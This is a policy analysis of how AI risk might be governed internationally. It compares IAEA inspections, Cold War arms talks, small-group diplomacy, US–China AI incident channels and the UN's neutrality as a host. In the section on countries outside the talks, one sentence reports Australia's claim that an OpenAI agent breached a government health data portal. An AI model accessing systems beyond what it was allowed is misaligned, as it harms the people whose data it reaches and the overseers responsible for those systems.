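The International Atomic Energy Agency's routine inspections missed a secret nuclear weapons programme in Iraq, part of it at a site the agency had been inspecting for years. Inspectors uncovered the programme after the Gulf War of 1991, when the Security Council gave them much wider powers there. In 1997 the agency's board approved a model Additional Protocol. The protocol requires states to supply more information and lets inspectors visit more places, often at 24 hours' notice, and test the surroundings for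 traces of undeclared work. Each state must still accept it separately, and Iran signed it in 2003 but never ratified it. The agency was forty years old when its board approved the protocol, whereas Guterres has asked for an AI framework in one year.

The five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers are also the permanent members of the Security Council. The treaty does not oblige them to accept inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), though each has volunteered some civilian sites. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. IAEA inspectors therefore have most authority over states without nuclear weapons. This is good evidence that powerful states can get others to accept inspection, but weak evidence that they will accept it themselves. An AI agency would need to inspect the United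 States and China first, because they lead AI development.

AI is also harder to inspect than uranium, which is why Grossi doubts that a nuclear-style system would work. Inspectors could count the specialised chips in the big data centres needed to train the largest models, so his objection is less convincing for training than for a finished model, which is a file that anyone with access can copy.

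### Iran since June 2025

The agency's dispute with Iran shows what can happen when a state withdraws cooperation. On 12 June 2025 the board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations because it had not explained nuclear material and activities at undeclared sites. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States bombed three of them on 22 June. Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), an Iranian news site's text of an IAEA report, describes what followed. The agency halted its checks when the attacks began and withdrew its inspectors at the end of June for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. Grossi replied that no state may suspend its safeguards agreement. In September he and Iran's foreign minister agreed on new inspection procedures in Cairo, but Iran declared the deal void in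 November.

Before the attacks, the IAEA calculated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, close to the 90% needed for a bomb. The agency no longer knows what happened to this stock. In November 2026 it reported that it could not conclude that Iran had diverted none of its declared material (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). This reflects missing evidence and does not prove a diversion. In the previous quarter, inspectors had visited only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Iran says it will not admit them to the damaged sites until the war that began in February 2026 has ended for good and it has received what it wants from the United States (Asharq Al-Awsat, *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*, 2026).

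When the IAEA finds a breach, it can withdraw technical help and suspend a state's membership rights, but it relies on the Security Council for anything stronger. ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026) notes that under the agency's statute the board "shall report" non-compliance to the Council. But the board postponed its report on Iran three times before voting for it in September 2026, by 23 votes to three. Russia and China voted against it, and either can veto sanctions. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the referral "an exercise in futility" in Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026). After the board's previous referral, in 2006, the Council did impose sanctions, and Russia and China voted for them. The agency's power to penalise therefore depends on how well the permanent members are getting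 along.

Iran blames the attacks for the loss of access. Its foreign ministry said it closed the sites because of "aggressive actions" by the United States and Israel, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). The Western powers reply that inspectors are ready to return and face no technical obstacle. The race example treats detection and punishment as separate, but in Iran, bombing that the IAEA had not ordered ended most of the detection. Other governments may conclude that opening a site to inspectors does not protect it from attack.

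Inspection still produced evidence that a forum could not have. The inspectors found uranium traces that Iran had not explained and measured its uranium stock closely enough to know how much is now unaccounted for. Without them, other governments would have had only Iran's statements and their own intelligence.

### Whether powerful states would consent

Defenders of a forum reply that the most powerful states will never accept such an authority. When two states have equal chances, as in the race example, both should want one, because it raises each from 2 to 3. But if A is ahead and values a race between them at 3.5, it prefers racing to mutual restraint and will refuse. Even an equal rival would refuse a penalty that bound it alone, since it would hold back while the other raced and end up with 1. Governments may also fear that inspectors will carry away military or commercial secrets.

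Current politics supports this reply. The United States rejects global governance of AI, and Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“* found no evidence that Washington or Beijing had committed to Guterres's framework. Even if every other state joined, the system would leave out the main competitors in AI.

Defenders of a forum also worry that demanding authority would drive powerful states away, and the Bridgetown summit offers slight support for this. Before the summit, the organisers expected a senior American diplomat and Chinese experts to attend, but the meeting was to be non-binding and exclude military AI. It is unknown whether either government would have sent anyone to negotiate a treaty.

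### Treaties that began as talks

Supporters of giving the UN more authority answer that governments can come to accept what they once refused, and that talks are one way to persuade them. The United States and the Soviet Union began talks on limiting strategic weapons in 1969 and signed their first agreements in 1972. The Soviet Union would not admit inspectors, so each side relied on satellites and other intelligence to check on the other. Talks on intermediate-range missiles opened in 1981, and the Soviet delegation walked out in 1983. Yet in 1987 the two governments signed a treaty that banned all their ground-launched missiles of that range and let each send inspectors to the other's bases.

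The Non-Proliferation Treaty also grew out of discussion, in this case at the UN, where Ireland raised the idea in the General Assembly in 1958. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts to a disarmament committee in Geneva, and the treaty opened for signature the next year. The discussion was not binding, but it led to compulsory inspection for most of the world.

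These examples show that talks can lead to authority, but not how often. Almost every treaty begins as talks, and many talks produce no treaty. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, and shortly before the Bridgetown summit they extended the negotiations to 2028, according to Berliner Zeitung. In the 1980s, it also helped the talks that a new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, wanted to cut the cost of the arms race. Even a treaty with inspectors can fail. The United States left the 1987 agreement in 2019 after accusing Russia of breaking it.

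The record favors talks that may lead to rules over a demand that states accept rules before they talk. A forum could host such talks without any authority of its own if it left governments free to negotiate a treaty that bound only those that ratified it. Some governments might still stay away for fear of where the talks would lead. The treaty would not have to give the UN new powers either. For example, the inspectors who checked the missile bases after 1987 worked for the American and Soviet governments.

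## The case for taking global risks elsewhere

The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated their 1987 missile treaty directly, without the UN. Some critics of a UN forum want states to handle other global risks the same way, in pairs or small groups. Others care less about where those talks take place, but want the UN to stay out of them and concentrate on ending wars.

### A UN for ending wars

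Daniel Forti, head of UN affairs at the International Crisis Group, argues for a narrower UN in *Back to Basics at the U.N.* (*Foreign Policy*, 20 April 2026). According to Forti, Guterres and the member states bet that, while the big powers were at odds, the UN could broker agreements on climate change, AI and pandemics more easily than it could end wars. He writes that this bet "has proven to be a bust" because the pressures that block cooperation on conflict also block it on everything else.

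Forti wants the next Secretary-General to keep private lines open to the permanent five while criticising them publicly when they break the Charter. When the Council is deadlocked, he thinks the Secretary-General should work with coalitions of middle powers and start initiatives without waiting for instructions. His model is the Black Sea grain deal. He also wants governments to keep investing in peacekeeping, which has shrunk by nearly 56% in ten years. He admits that a bolder Secretary-General would be rebuffed more often. Early in his term, Guterres was personally involved in peace efforts in Cyprus and Libya, and the parties rejected them.

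But if rivalry blocks both kinds of work equally, it is no reason to prefer one to the other. So Forti also argues that the UN's credibility depends on the task its founders gave it, and that its missions are hard to replace, as governments found when they set up their own in Gaza, Haiti and Somalia.

The UN has lost credibility on war and peace. In September 2025, Crisis Group staff asked politicians and officials from around the world about President Donald Trump's view that the UN was irrelevant to peace and security. All of them agreed that it was failing in its main duty to prevent war, according to SDG Action's *Can the UN still make peace?* The article adds that most members think Guterres has devoted too little energy to conflict. But more effort from him might not have ended the wars in Ukraine or Gaza, over which permanent members used their vetoes.

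Forti may also be too quick to call the bet a failure. In May 2025 the members of the World Health Organization adopted a pandemic agreement, though the United States took no part. On 19 November 2026 Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen, China. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that their joint declaration promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no timetable and did not mention the wars in Ukraine or Iran. The three leaders apparently found a shared danger easier to address than a war, much as Guterres had expected. But they reached this agreement without him, which is a problem for anyone who wants the UN to host such talks.

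### Mission inflation

Ferid Belhaj, a former World Bank vice-president, reaches a similar conclusion from the way the UN has grown. His paper for a Moroccan think tank, *The Secretary-General of Everything and the United Nations of Nothing* (Belhaj, 2026), distinguishes mission creep from "mission inflation". Mission creep is a gradual extension beyond an original task. In mission inflation, an organisation's objectives multiply faster than the authority and tools it needs to achieve them, and it is eventually blamed for results it cannot produce.

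His main example is development. Governments, development banks and specialised agencies did most of the work on the UN's eight Millennium Development Goals. In 2015 states adopted 17 Sustainable Development Goals, which have 169 targets and more than 200 indicators. The Secretariat took on more of the coordination, although it does not control the institutions that have to carry out the goals.

Belhaj thinks that a Secretary-General's scarcest resource is attention, even though the UN is also very short of money. If a Secretary-General works 240 days a year and divides them equally among 30 priorities, each gets eight days. A mediation that needs six weeks must take the time from something else. He would have the Secretariat ask four questions before it launches any large initiative:

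- Does an existing institution have a clear mandate in the field?
- Does that institution have stronger operational or financial tools?
- Would the Secretariat add political value that nobody else can supply?
- What can the UN stop doing to make room?

A new forum on pandemics would probably fail this test, because the World Health Organization already has the mandate and the specialists. A forum on AI accidents has a better chance, because no specialised agency is clearly responsible for the subject. Even Belhaj says that a Secretary-General can put peace before states that might otherwise refuse to speak to one another, and he accepts that the Secretariat should convene other institutions when a political obstacle requires it. His argument is strong against a Secretariat that tries to manage AI policy but much weaker against one that invites two rivals to a meeting.

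The limits of "war and peace" are also hard to define, because a government might mistake an AI accident for an attack, as in the power-grid example. A Secretary-General who had dealt only with wars would then have to deal with AI without any practice. NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Back to Basics* observes that almost everyone wants the UN to return to the basics, "but few agree on what they are".

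### Washington's version

US officials also use the slogan "back to basics," and by September 2025 they were taking some credit for getting the UN there, according to the Stimson Center's *How to Deal with Trump at UNGA 80*. Trump told the General Assembly that month that "empty words don't solve war" and that the UN wrote strongly worded letters and never followed them up.

Forti might agree with that sentence, but Trump's programme is very different from his. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, describes a drive to stop international organisations working on subjects such as climate and gender, and a deliberate shift to one-on-one bargaining, through which Washington hopes to win more concessions. In Shenzhen, Trump said that he, Xi and Putin would discuss protecting their sovereignty from "rogue globalist organizations such as the International Criminal Court", according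 to The Brandon Sun's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). On the same trip, he told Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States opposed any globalist regulation of AI and would not let it happen, as Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ* reports.

On 7 January 2026 Trump ordered the United States to leave 66 international organisations. Thirty-one were UN bodies, which he told his government to stop funding and attending as far as the law allowed. Leaving the UN's climate convention and population fund would fit a drive against mission creep. But the list also included the UN's Peacebuilding Commission and Peacebuilding Fund, which exist to stop countries from sliding back into war. The other 35 organisations were outside the UN, and some, such as the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, were the kind of smaller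 group that might take over the UN's work. The order makes more sense as a preference for deals that Washington can negotiate alone than as a plan to make the UN better at ending wars or a move from large groups to small ones.

### Why small groups bargain more easily

The theoretical case for small groups is independent of Trump's motives. Moisés Naím, a Venezuelan writer and former trade minister, called the approach "minilateralism" in 2009. He argued that governments should bring together the smallest number of countries that can have the largest effect on a problem, because talks among nearly two hundred countries so often fail.

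One reason is that agreement tends to get harder as more states take part. Among *n* states there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair may have a quarrel that affects the talks. An agreement may also need everyone's consent. If each government independently has a 95% chance of accepting a draft, the chance that all of them accept it is 0.95 to the power *n*. The table gives both figures for two rivals, a group of seven allies, the 29 founders of China's new AI organisation, and the whole UN.

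| States | Pairs | Chance that all accept |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 90% |
| 7 | 21 | 70% |
| 29 | 406 | 23% |
| 193 | 18,528 | 0.005% |

These figures exaggerate the problem, because many governments follow an ally or a regional group rather than deciding independently, and because the General Assembly can adopt a text by vote. But an Assembly vote does not make an unwilling government report its accidents. If an agreement depends on particular states carrying it out, each of them has to accept it.

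The American economist Mancur Olson gave another reason in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). He argued that small groups are more likely to provide something that benefits all their members, because each member receives a larger share of the benefit. Suppose a safety measure costs 10 and produces benefits worth 30. A government that receives half the benefits gains by paying for the measure alone, but one that receives a hundredth does not. Holding a smaller meeting does not increase anyone's share, however, because a threat such as an engineered virus faces all 193 UN members whether or not they attend. Olson's argument therefore supports smaller meetings only where a few states have so much at stake that they would pay for safety without the others.

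Which countries take part matters even more. The United States and Russia each have more than 5,000 nuclear warheads and China has more than 600. Together they hold about nine-tenths of the world's total. An agreement among these three could remove much of the danger, most of which would remain if only the other 190 UN members agreed.

Another invented example shows the trade-off between a small meeting and a large one. Suppose the United States and China account for 80% of the danger from advanced AI and have a 50% chance of reaching an agreement that deals with their share. All 193 states could deal with the whole danger, but have only a 10% chance of agreeing. The expected reduction in danger is 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% for the pair, compared with 10% for the full membership. Now suppose the two countries account for only 15% of the danger from new diseases, which can start almost anywhere. With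 the same chances of agreement, the expected reduction is 7.5% for the pair, which is less than the 10% for the full membership.

The case for small groups is therefore strongest for nuclear weapons and weakest for pandemics. It is strong for AI as long as two countries lead the field, but it will weaken if dangerous models become cheap to build or easy to copy.

### The US–China channel

American and Chinese officials had tried to talk about AI in private before 2026. Xi and President Joe Biden authorised talks after they met near San Francisco in 2023, and delegations met in Switzerland the following year. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) cites four people who attended as saying that the Chinese side dismissed American fears of runaway AI as academic and turned to US export controls. In November 2024 the two presidents did agree to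 keep AI out of the command of nuclear weapons. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue, but says they "didn't seem particularly interested". Interest returned in the spring of 2026, when Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic that was unusually good at breaking into computer systems, alarmed both governments.

On 20 September 2026 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York. The proposal left out export controls on chips (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026), which had taken over the talks in Switzerland. Less than a week later, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the two governments announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and agreed to set up a channel for reporting incidents. Their official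 texts, both quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, but the US text calls the technology "super intelligence" and schedules the next exchange by November rather than in November, as the Chinese text does.

On 10 November Bessent said the two sides also expected to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Trump and Xi then discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account is more general. In Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi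 asks both sides to communicate more about AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that Trump announced "joint guardrails" the next day but did not say what they would be or when the two governments would negotiate them.

As of early December, there seem to be no public reports that the incident channel is working or that officials have held a separate session of the dialogue. The two presidents plan to meet again in mid-December at the Miami summit of the G20 group of large economies.

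A US-China channel for reporting AI incidents would need a good deal of preparation. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government must first require its own AI companies to report serious incidents. The governments must then agree how bad an incident has to be before one notifies the other, and they would probably need technical staff to run the system. Moving talks out of the UN would therefore still require officials and procedures, but they would be in two national governments, which can at least classify what they hear.

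The channel has already survived one quarrel, at least formally. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. Beijing objected, but the presidents still discussed AI three days later. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, told a panel that September's limited results might be close to the most the relationship would allow. Those results were still more than the UN had obtained from the same two governments, and they were announced less than a week after the American proposal.

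### Rival clubs

The Group of Seven (G7) consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. In 2023 its members agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI, and companies now publish reports on how they follow it. Seven allies with similar economies could agree on the code fairly quickly. But China is not a member, so the group can do little about a race between American and Chinese laboratories.

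The G7 once included a rival, Russia, which joined in the late 1990s to make it the G8. In 2002 the members pledged up to $20 billion to secure and destroy dangerous weapons and materials, mostly in Russia. The programme helped dismantle nuclear submarines and destroy chemical weapons, a better record of risk reduction than most large conferences have. The other members suspended Russia in 2014 after it annexed Crimea. They had good reason, but they lost a place to talk to Russia just as relations became more dangerous.

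China has started its own intergovernmental organization for AI. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. It is meant to keep AI "beneficial, safe and fair", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The number of signatories has since reached 38, according to *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*, published by the Russian business site Klerk.ru. No member of the G7 or the European Union was among the original 29, according to The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club*.

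Sources disagree on whether the organisation competes with the UN. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) cites a report in the Chinese magazine *Caixin* that describes it as a push to shape the rules outside the UN system. Klerk.ru writes that it treats the UN as its central platform. Guterres attended the signing and said at the conference in Shanghai the next day that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies". The organisation has 29 founding members, but most frontier AI companies are in a country that has not joined.

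Before the APEC summit in Shenzhen, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, invited the United States to join WAICO (UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit*). According to the same report, observers see the organisation as a competitor to Pax Silica, an American initiative to keep AI and chip supply chains out of Chinese hands. American membership looks unlikely for other reasons too. At WAICO's first summit, in Beijing, an Iranian official claimed that the United States and Israel had used AI in the war on Iran and that 168 pupils at one school had died as a result (Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*). Iran could make the same accusation at the UN, but an American delegate could answer it there.

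If the G7 and the Chinese organisation each write safety standards, companies may face two sets of rules, and governments may judge a standard by who wrote it. Each group would then give little weight to the other's accident reports. This has not happened yet, and the open invitation to Washington is some evidence that it will not, but no original signatory belongs to both groups.

The Board of Peace takes on the UN's oldest task, keeping the peace. In November 2025 the Security Council welcomed it as a transitional administration for Gaza, with Russia and China abstaining. The charter that Trump and other leaders signed in Davos in January 2026 does not mention Gaza and lets the board work in any area that conflict affects or threatens. It makes Trump chairman. He chooses which states to invite, and the board's decisions need his approval. A state's membership ends after three years unless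 he renews it or the state pays more than $1 billion in the first year. France and several other European governments declined to join.

A board like this, where only one person has a veto, can act faster than a body where five states have one. But China and Russia could hardly accept it as the venue for a dispute with the United States. Clubs have a milder form of this problem, because the host government can exclude a member with which it has a dispute. In November 2025, Trump announced that he would not invite South Africa, a full member of the G20, to the Miami summit.

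### Countries outside the room

Two powers that negotiate alone will give priority to reducing their own losses. Suppose a precaution would cost the United States and China 10 between them, reduce their own expected losses from AI accidents by 6, and reduce everyone else's by 30. The two powers would lose 4 by adopting it, so they refuse, even though the world would gain 26. If the other countries were present, they could offer the two powers something worth more than 4, such as a trade concession, and everyone could gain.

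This may not work in practice. Each of the 191 other governments would rather have another make the concession, and the poorest have little to offer. But governments that are absent cannot even try, or tell the powers how large their own losses would be.

Other countries already face this harm. Australia says that an AI agent belonging to OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, breached one of its government health data portals, according to VOA. An alert from Washington to Beijing would not warn Australia. As an American ally, Australia would probably hear another way, but Bolivia or Chad might not.

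Small groups may also make agreements that harm other countries. In Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and Putin pledged to uphold the immunity of state officials in international courts. The International Criminal Court has issued an arrest warrant for Putin over alleged war crimes in Ukraine, which Moscow denies. "The big powers dictate, the small powers suffer," Jonathan Eyal of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, told The Korea Times. The UN does not prevent this, since the permanent five also protect one another's interests, but smaller states can at least object there in front of the great powers' delegates.

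### Lines that either side can cut

Bilateral channels have often closed during the crises they are meant for. In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. China responded by cancelling talks between military commanders and suspending unrelated talks on climate change. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister refused to take a call from his American counterpart. The two governments restored most of their military contacts late that year, but in July 2024 China suspended separate talks on nuclear arms control in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan.

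A channel can also fail without anyone cutting it. The AI talks that began in Switzerland lapsed when the US government changed. They were revived in May 2026, about 18 months after the agreement of November 2024, and AI models improved greatly in that time.

Governments can walk out of UN meetings too, but they rarely withdraw their missions from New York. The two delegations therefore stay within a few streets of each other and can resume contact without first agreeing to restore it. Xi seems to see the value of more regular contact. According to Kang in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*, he proposed at Shenzhen that the three powers hold routine high-level exchanges and set up a mechanism for communicating in a crisis. The declaration promises only a nuclear dialogue, with no date, which falls well short of his proposal.

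### Dividing the work

States have sometimes let a small group negotiate an agreement and a larger one carry it out. In September 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, the American and Russian foreign ministers met in Geneva and agreed on a plan to remove Syria's chemical weapons. The Security Council made the plan binding two weeks later, and a joint mission of the UN and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons supervised the work. The last of about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals left Syria in June 2014. Syria had not declared everything, and investigators later found that its government had used sarin again in 2017. Still, the two powers needed help to remove the stockpile, and the Council could not have acted until they agreed.

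Climate talks followed a similar order. The United States and China announced national targets together in November 2014, and thirteen months later nearly every state adopted the Paris Agreement. The UN brought in the wider membership, after the two largest emitters had given other states reason to believe the effort was serious. The United States has since left the agreement twice, so wide membership was not enough to keep both powers in.

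On AI, the United States and China could keep urgent alerts, where secrecy and speed matter most, in their own channel. The UN could then pass an agreed account to other governments and collect reports from countries where American or Chinese systems had caused harm. It could also bring members of the G7 and of China's organisation together to compare standards. The Secretary-General would not need to chair the bargaining between the two powers, which would partly answer Belhaj's worry about attention. But the two powers might tell the UN nothing important.

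The UN could also serve as a fallback when the bilateral channel between the US and China closes. Suppose that channel is closed 20% of the time and the UN is unusable for talks on AI 40% of the time. If the causes are unrelated, both are closed only 8% of the time, so the UN keeps the two governments in contact for an extra 12% of the time. But if the UN is unusable for 90% of the time that the bilateral channel is closed, both are closed 18% of the time and the UN adds only 2%. Forti's claim that the same pressures block every kind of cooperation implies a figure close to 2%. A war over Taiwan would probably close both channels, but a dispute over chips or a stray balloon might close only the bilateral one, and both governments would still have delegates in New York.

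## Whether the UN is neutral ground

A neutral forum favours no party. A meeting can favour one through its venue, chair, staff, money, agenda or information, and a host may be fair in some of these respects but not others. If the United States and China closed their direct channel and turned to the UN in New York, they would meet on American soil, under a Secretary-General whose appointment either could have vetoed, in an organisation that gets about 42% of its regular budget from the two of them.

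### Visas and the American host

The 1947 Headquarters Agreement between the UN and the United States forbids American authorities to obstruct travel to or from the New York headquarters by delegates, UN officials and other people the UN invites (Section 11). The rule applies whatever the relations between the travellers' governments and Washington (Section 12), and the United States must issue visas free of charge and as promptly as possible (Section 13). When Congress approved the agreement, however, it added that nothing in it would weaken the country's right to protect its security. American governments have relied on that clause to refuse visas, but UN lawyers dispute that it limits the agreement.

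The United States has repeatedly kept foreign leaders and diplomats from attending the UN in New York. In November 1988 it denied a visa to Yasser Arafat, the Palestinian leader. The General Assembly voted by 154 to 2 to move its debate on Palestine to Geneva, where he spoke in December. In 2014 the United States denied a visa to Iran's choice of UN ambassador, Hamid Aboutalebi, over his links to the students who seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979. In January 2020 it refused Iran's foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, a visa for a Security Council debate, days after an American drone killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani. In 2025 it barred the Palestinian president, Mahmoud Abbas, and about 80 other officials, and the Assembly voted by 145 to 5 to let Abbas speak by video.

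Visa problems have also delayed talks on weapons. In April 2019 the UN Disarmament Commission, to which every member state belongs, could not formally open its session because the head of Russia's delegation had no visa. That October Russia said 18 of its delegates were still waiting for visas to attend the Assembly's disarmament committee, which started late. The committee rejected a Russian proposal to hold its next session in Geneva or Vienna.

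Most US visa refusals for UN meetings have affected Iranians, Palestinians and Russians, and most governments on bad terms with Washington still keep a resident mission in New York. Barring visitors would harm a forum on technical dangers more than an ordinary debate, because the engineer who can explain an AI failure probably does not work at the mission. The United States also controls when visas arrive, and a two-week delay can make a visitor miss the meeting.

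The UN can partly solve this by meeting at one of its other offices, as it did in Geneva for Arafat. But some countries no longer regard Geneva as neutral. Switzerland adopted the European Union's sanctions on Russia in 2022, and UN-hosted talks there on a new Syrian constitution stopped that summer after Russia objected to the location. The United States and China have no such dispute with Switzerland. A Secretary-General would therefore have to choose a city for each pair of rivals, which would be inconvenient but inexpensive.

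### "No neutral men"

The Soviet Union made the most direct attack on the idea of a neutral Secretary-General. In July 1960 the Security Council sent UN troops to the Congo, which had just become independent of Belgium and was breaking apart. In September the Congolese president dismissed the prime minister, Patrice Lumumba, whom Moscow supported. Andrew Cordier, the American UN official in charge, closed the airports and the capital's radio station to prevent bloodshed. The closures hurt Lumumba far more than the president, who could broadcast from a friendly station across the river.

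On 23 September 1960 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, accused the Secretary-General, Dag Hammarskjöld of Sweden, of siding with the colonial powers. He asked the General Assembly to replace the office with three people, one each from the Western, communist and neutral states. Khrushchev later told the American columnist Walter Lippmann that there were neutral countries but no neutral men. All three officials would have had to agree before the Secretariat acted, so each bloc could have vetoed how the UN carried out its decisions as well as the decisions themselves.

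Secretary-General Dag Hammarskjöld argued that an international official can be neutral in a lecture at Oxford on 30 May 1961, *The International Civil Servant in Law and in Fact*. He granted that everyone has sympathies and ideals, but argued that an official can recognise his own and stop them from influencing his work, as we ask every judge to do. He thought that vague instructions posed a harder problem. Members of the Security Council or the General Assembly may agree on wording and then disagree about what it requires. A Secretary-General who refuses to act abandons the task and may help one side, but to act he must choose an interpretation. Hammarskjöld said that he should base this choice on the Charter, the UN's own decisions and accepted legal principles. If respect for law and truth then brought the official into conflict with some government, Hammarskjöld said, that conflict was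 "a sign of his neutrality".

This is a good answer to Khrushchev's claim that impartial officials cannot exist, but it does not make governments trust them. Unlike a judge, who can rule against a party that distrusts the court, a Secretary-General who hosts talks needs both parties to come back. Moscow had stopped recognising Hammarskjöld in February 1961, after the news of Lumumba's murder. It had done much the same to his Norwegian predecessor, Trygve Lie, for supporting the defence of South Korea. Few neutral states backed the three-person plan, and the Soviet government dropped it after Hammarskjöld died in a plane crash that September. In November it accepted a single successor, U Thant of Burma.

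Khrushchev's plan for three leaders who must agree would do less harm in a forum than it would have done to the UN of 1960, because deadlock among leaders can paralyse an army in the field, and a forum doesn't deploy troops. Two co-chairs, each acceptable to one rival, could delay an agenda or a summary but do little other harm. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026, had co-chairs from El Salvador and Estonia.

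The present staff are also less independent of their governments than Article 100 of the Charter implies. Since 2007 Americans have led the department for political affairs, which supports the Secretary-General's good offices, and Chinese diplomats have led the department for economic and social affairs. French officials have run peacekeeping for even longer. A Russian took charge of the UN's counter-terrorism office when it was set up in 2017. Wu Hongbo, who headed the economic department until 2017, later said on Chinese television that he had ordered the removal of a Uyghur activist from a UN meeting, and that a Chinese official at the UN must defend China's interests. Before handing over details of a laboratory accident, a government would want to know which officials will read them.

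### What the largest payers can withhold

The UN depends on a few members for much of its money. Engelsberg Ideas' *Can the United Nations survive?* puts the American share of the regular budget at 22% and the Chinese share at 20%, with 26% and 23% of the separate peacekeeping budget. The regular budget for 2026 is $3.45 billion, according to the United Nations' *Fifth Committee Approves $3.45 Billion Proposed Budget for 2026* (2025), so the American share is about $760 million and the Chinese share about $690 million. Most members pay 1% or less.

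According to Engelsberg Ideas, in February 2026 the United States owed the UN nearly $4 billion, China $597 million and Russia $72 million. All members together owed the regular budget a record $1.57 billion at the end of 2025, according to the United Nations' *Fifth Committee (Administrative and Budgetary) Approves Five Texts* (2026), so much of the American debt must be for peacekeeping and other accounts. Guterres warned that the UN could run out of cash by July. On 30 June the Assembly agreed, on a trial basis, to change a rule that had made the UN return unspent money to members even when it had never received that money. At a United Nations briefing the next day, Guterres said he had sought the change for almost a decade.

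Withholding money has changed UN decisions. In 1999 Congress offered to pay $926 million of American arrears if the UN met a list of conditions, including a lower American share. The Assembly cut the maximum share from 25% to 22% the following year. The Soviet Union and France also refused to pay for the Congo operation, and in 1964 the Assembly went through most of a session without voting to avoid deciding whether the Soviet Union had lost its vote over the unpaid money.

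Those cases concerned budgets and missions, and there is much less evidence that debtors can use their arrears to gain favourable treatment in the Secretary-General's diplomacy. Despite the American arrears, Guterres repeatedly criticised the United States for its military operation in Venezuela, as well as Russia for invading Ukraine. A meeting also costs far less than a peacekeeping mission. The more likely harm is that budget cuts leave too few staff to prepare meetings. The 2026 budget reduced staffing by nearly 19%, and the UN abolished 2,900 posts at the start of the year.

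### The vote of November 2026

Any member can propose a subject to the General Assembly, and a majority can adopt a text on it. This treats members equally, but it may be unfair to a country whose rival has more allies. On 24 November 2026 the Second Committee, where all members discuss economic matters, approved a Russian draft on the UN's scientific panel on AI and on the Global Dialogue. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it. The draft affirmed the UN's role in bringing countries together on non-military uses of AI in development.

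A UN committee approved a draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which relays the UN's press release, though Russia's mission counted 42 abstentions. China, India and Brazil voted in favour. The United States, the European Union's members, Japan, Canada and Australia were among those that voted against. Abstentions do not count towards the result, so a text can pass with the support of 79 of 193 states.

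The opponents had different complaints. The United States said the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. Ireland, for the European Union, said it departed from an earlier commitment and was an attempt to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before the real discussion had begun. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural, and the United Kingdom said the vote proved there was no consensus. Some states that did not oppose the text had doubts too. Mexico voted for it but asked members to respect the existing mandates of the panel and the dialogue. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to participate properly in the next dialogue.

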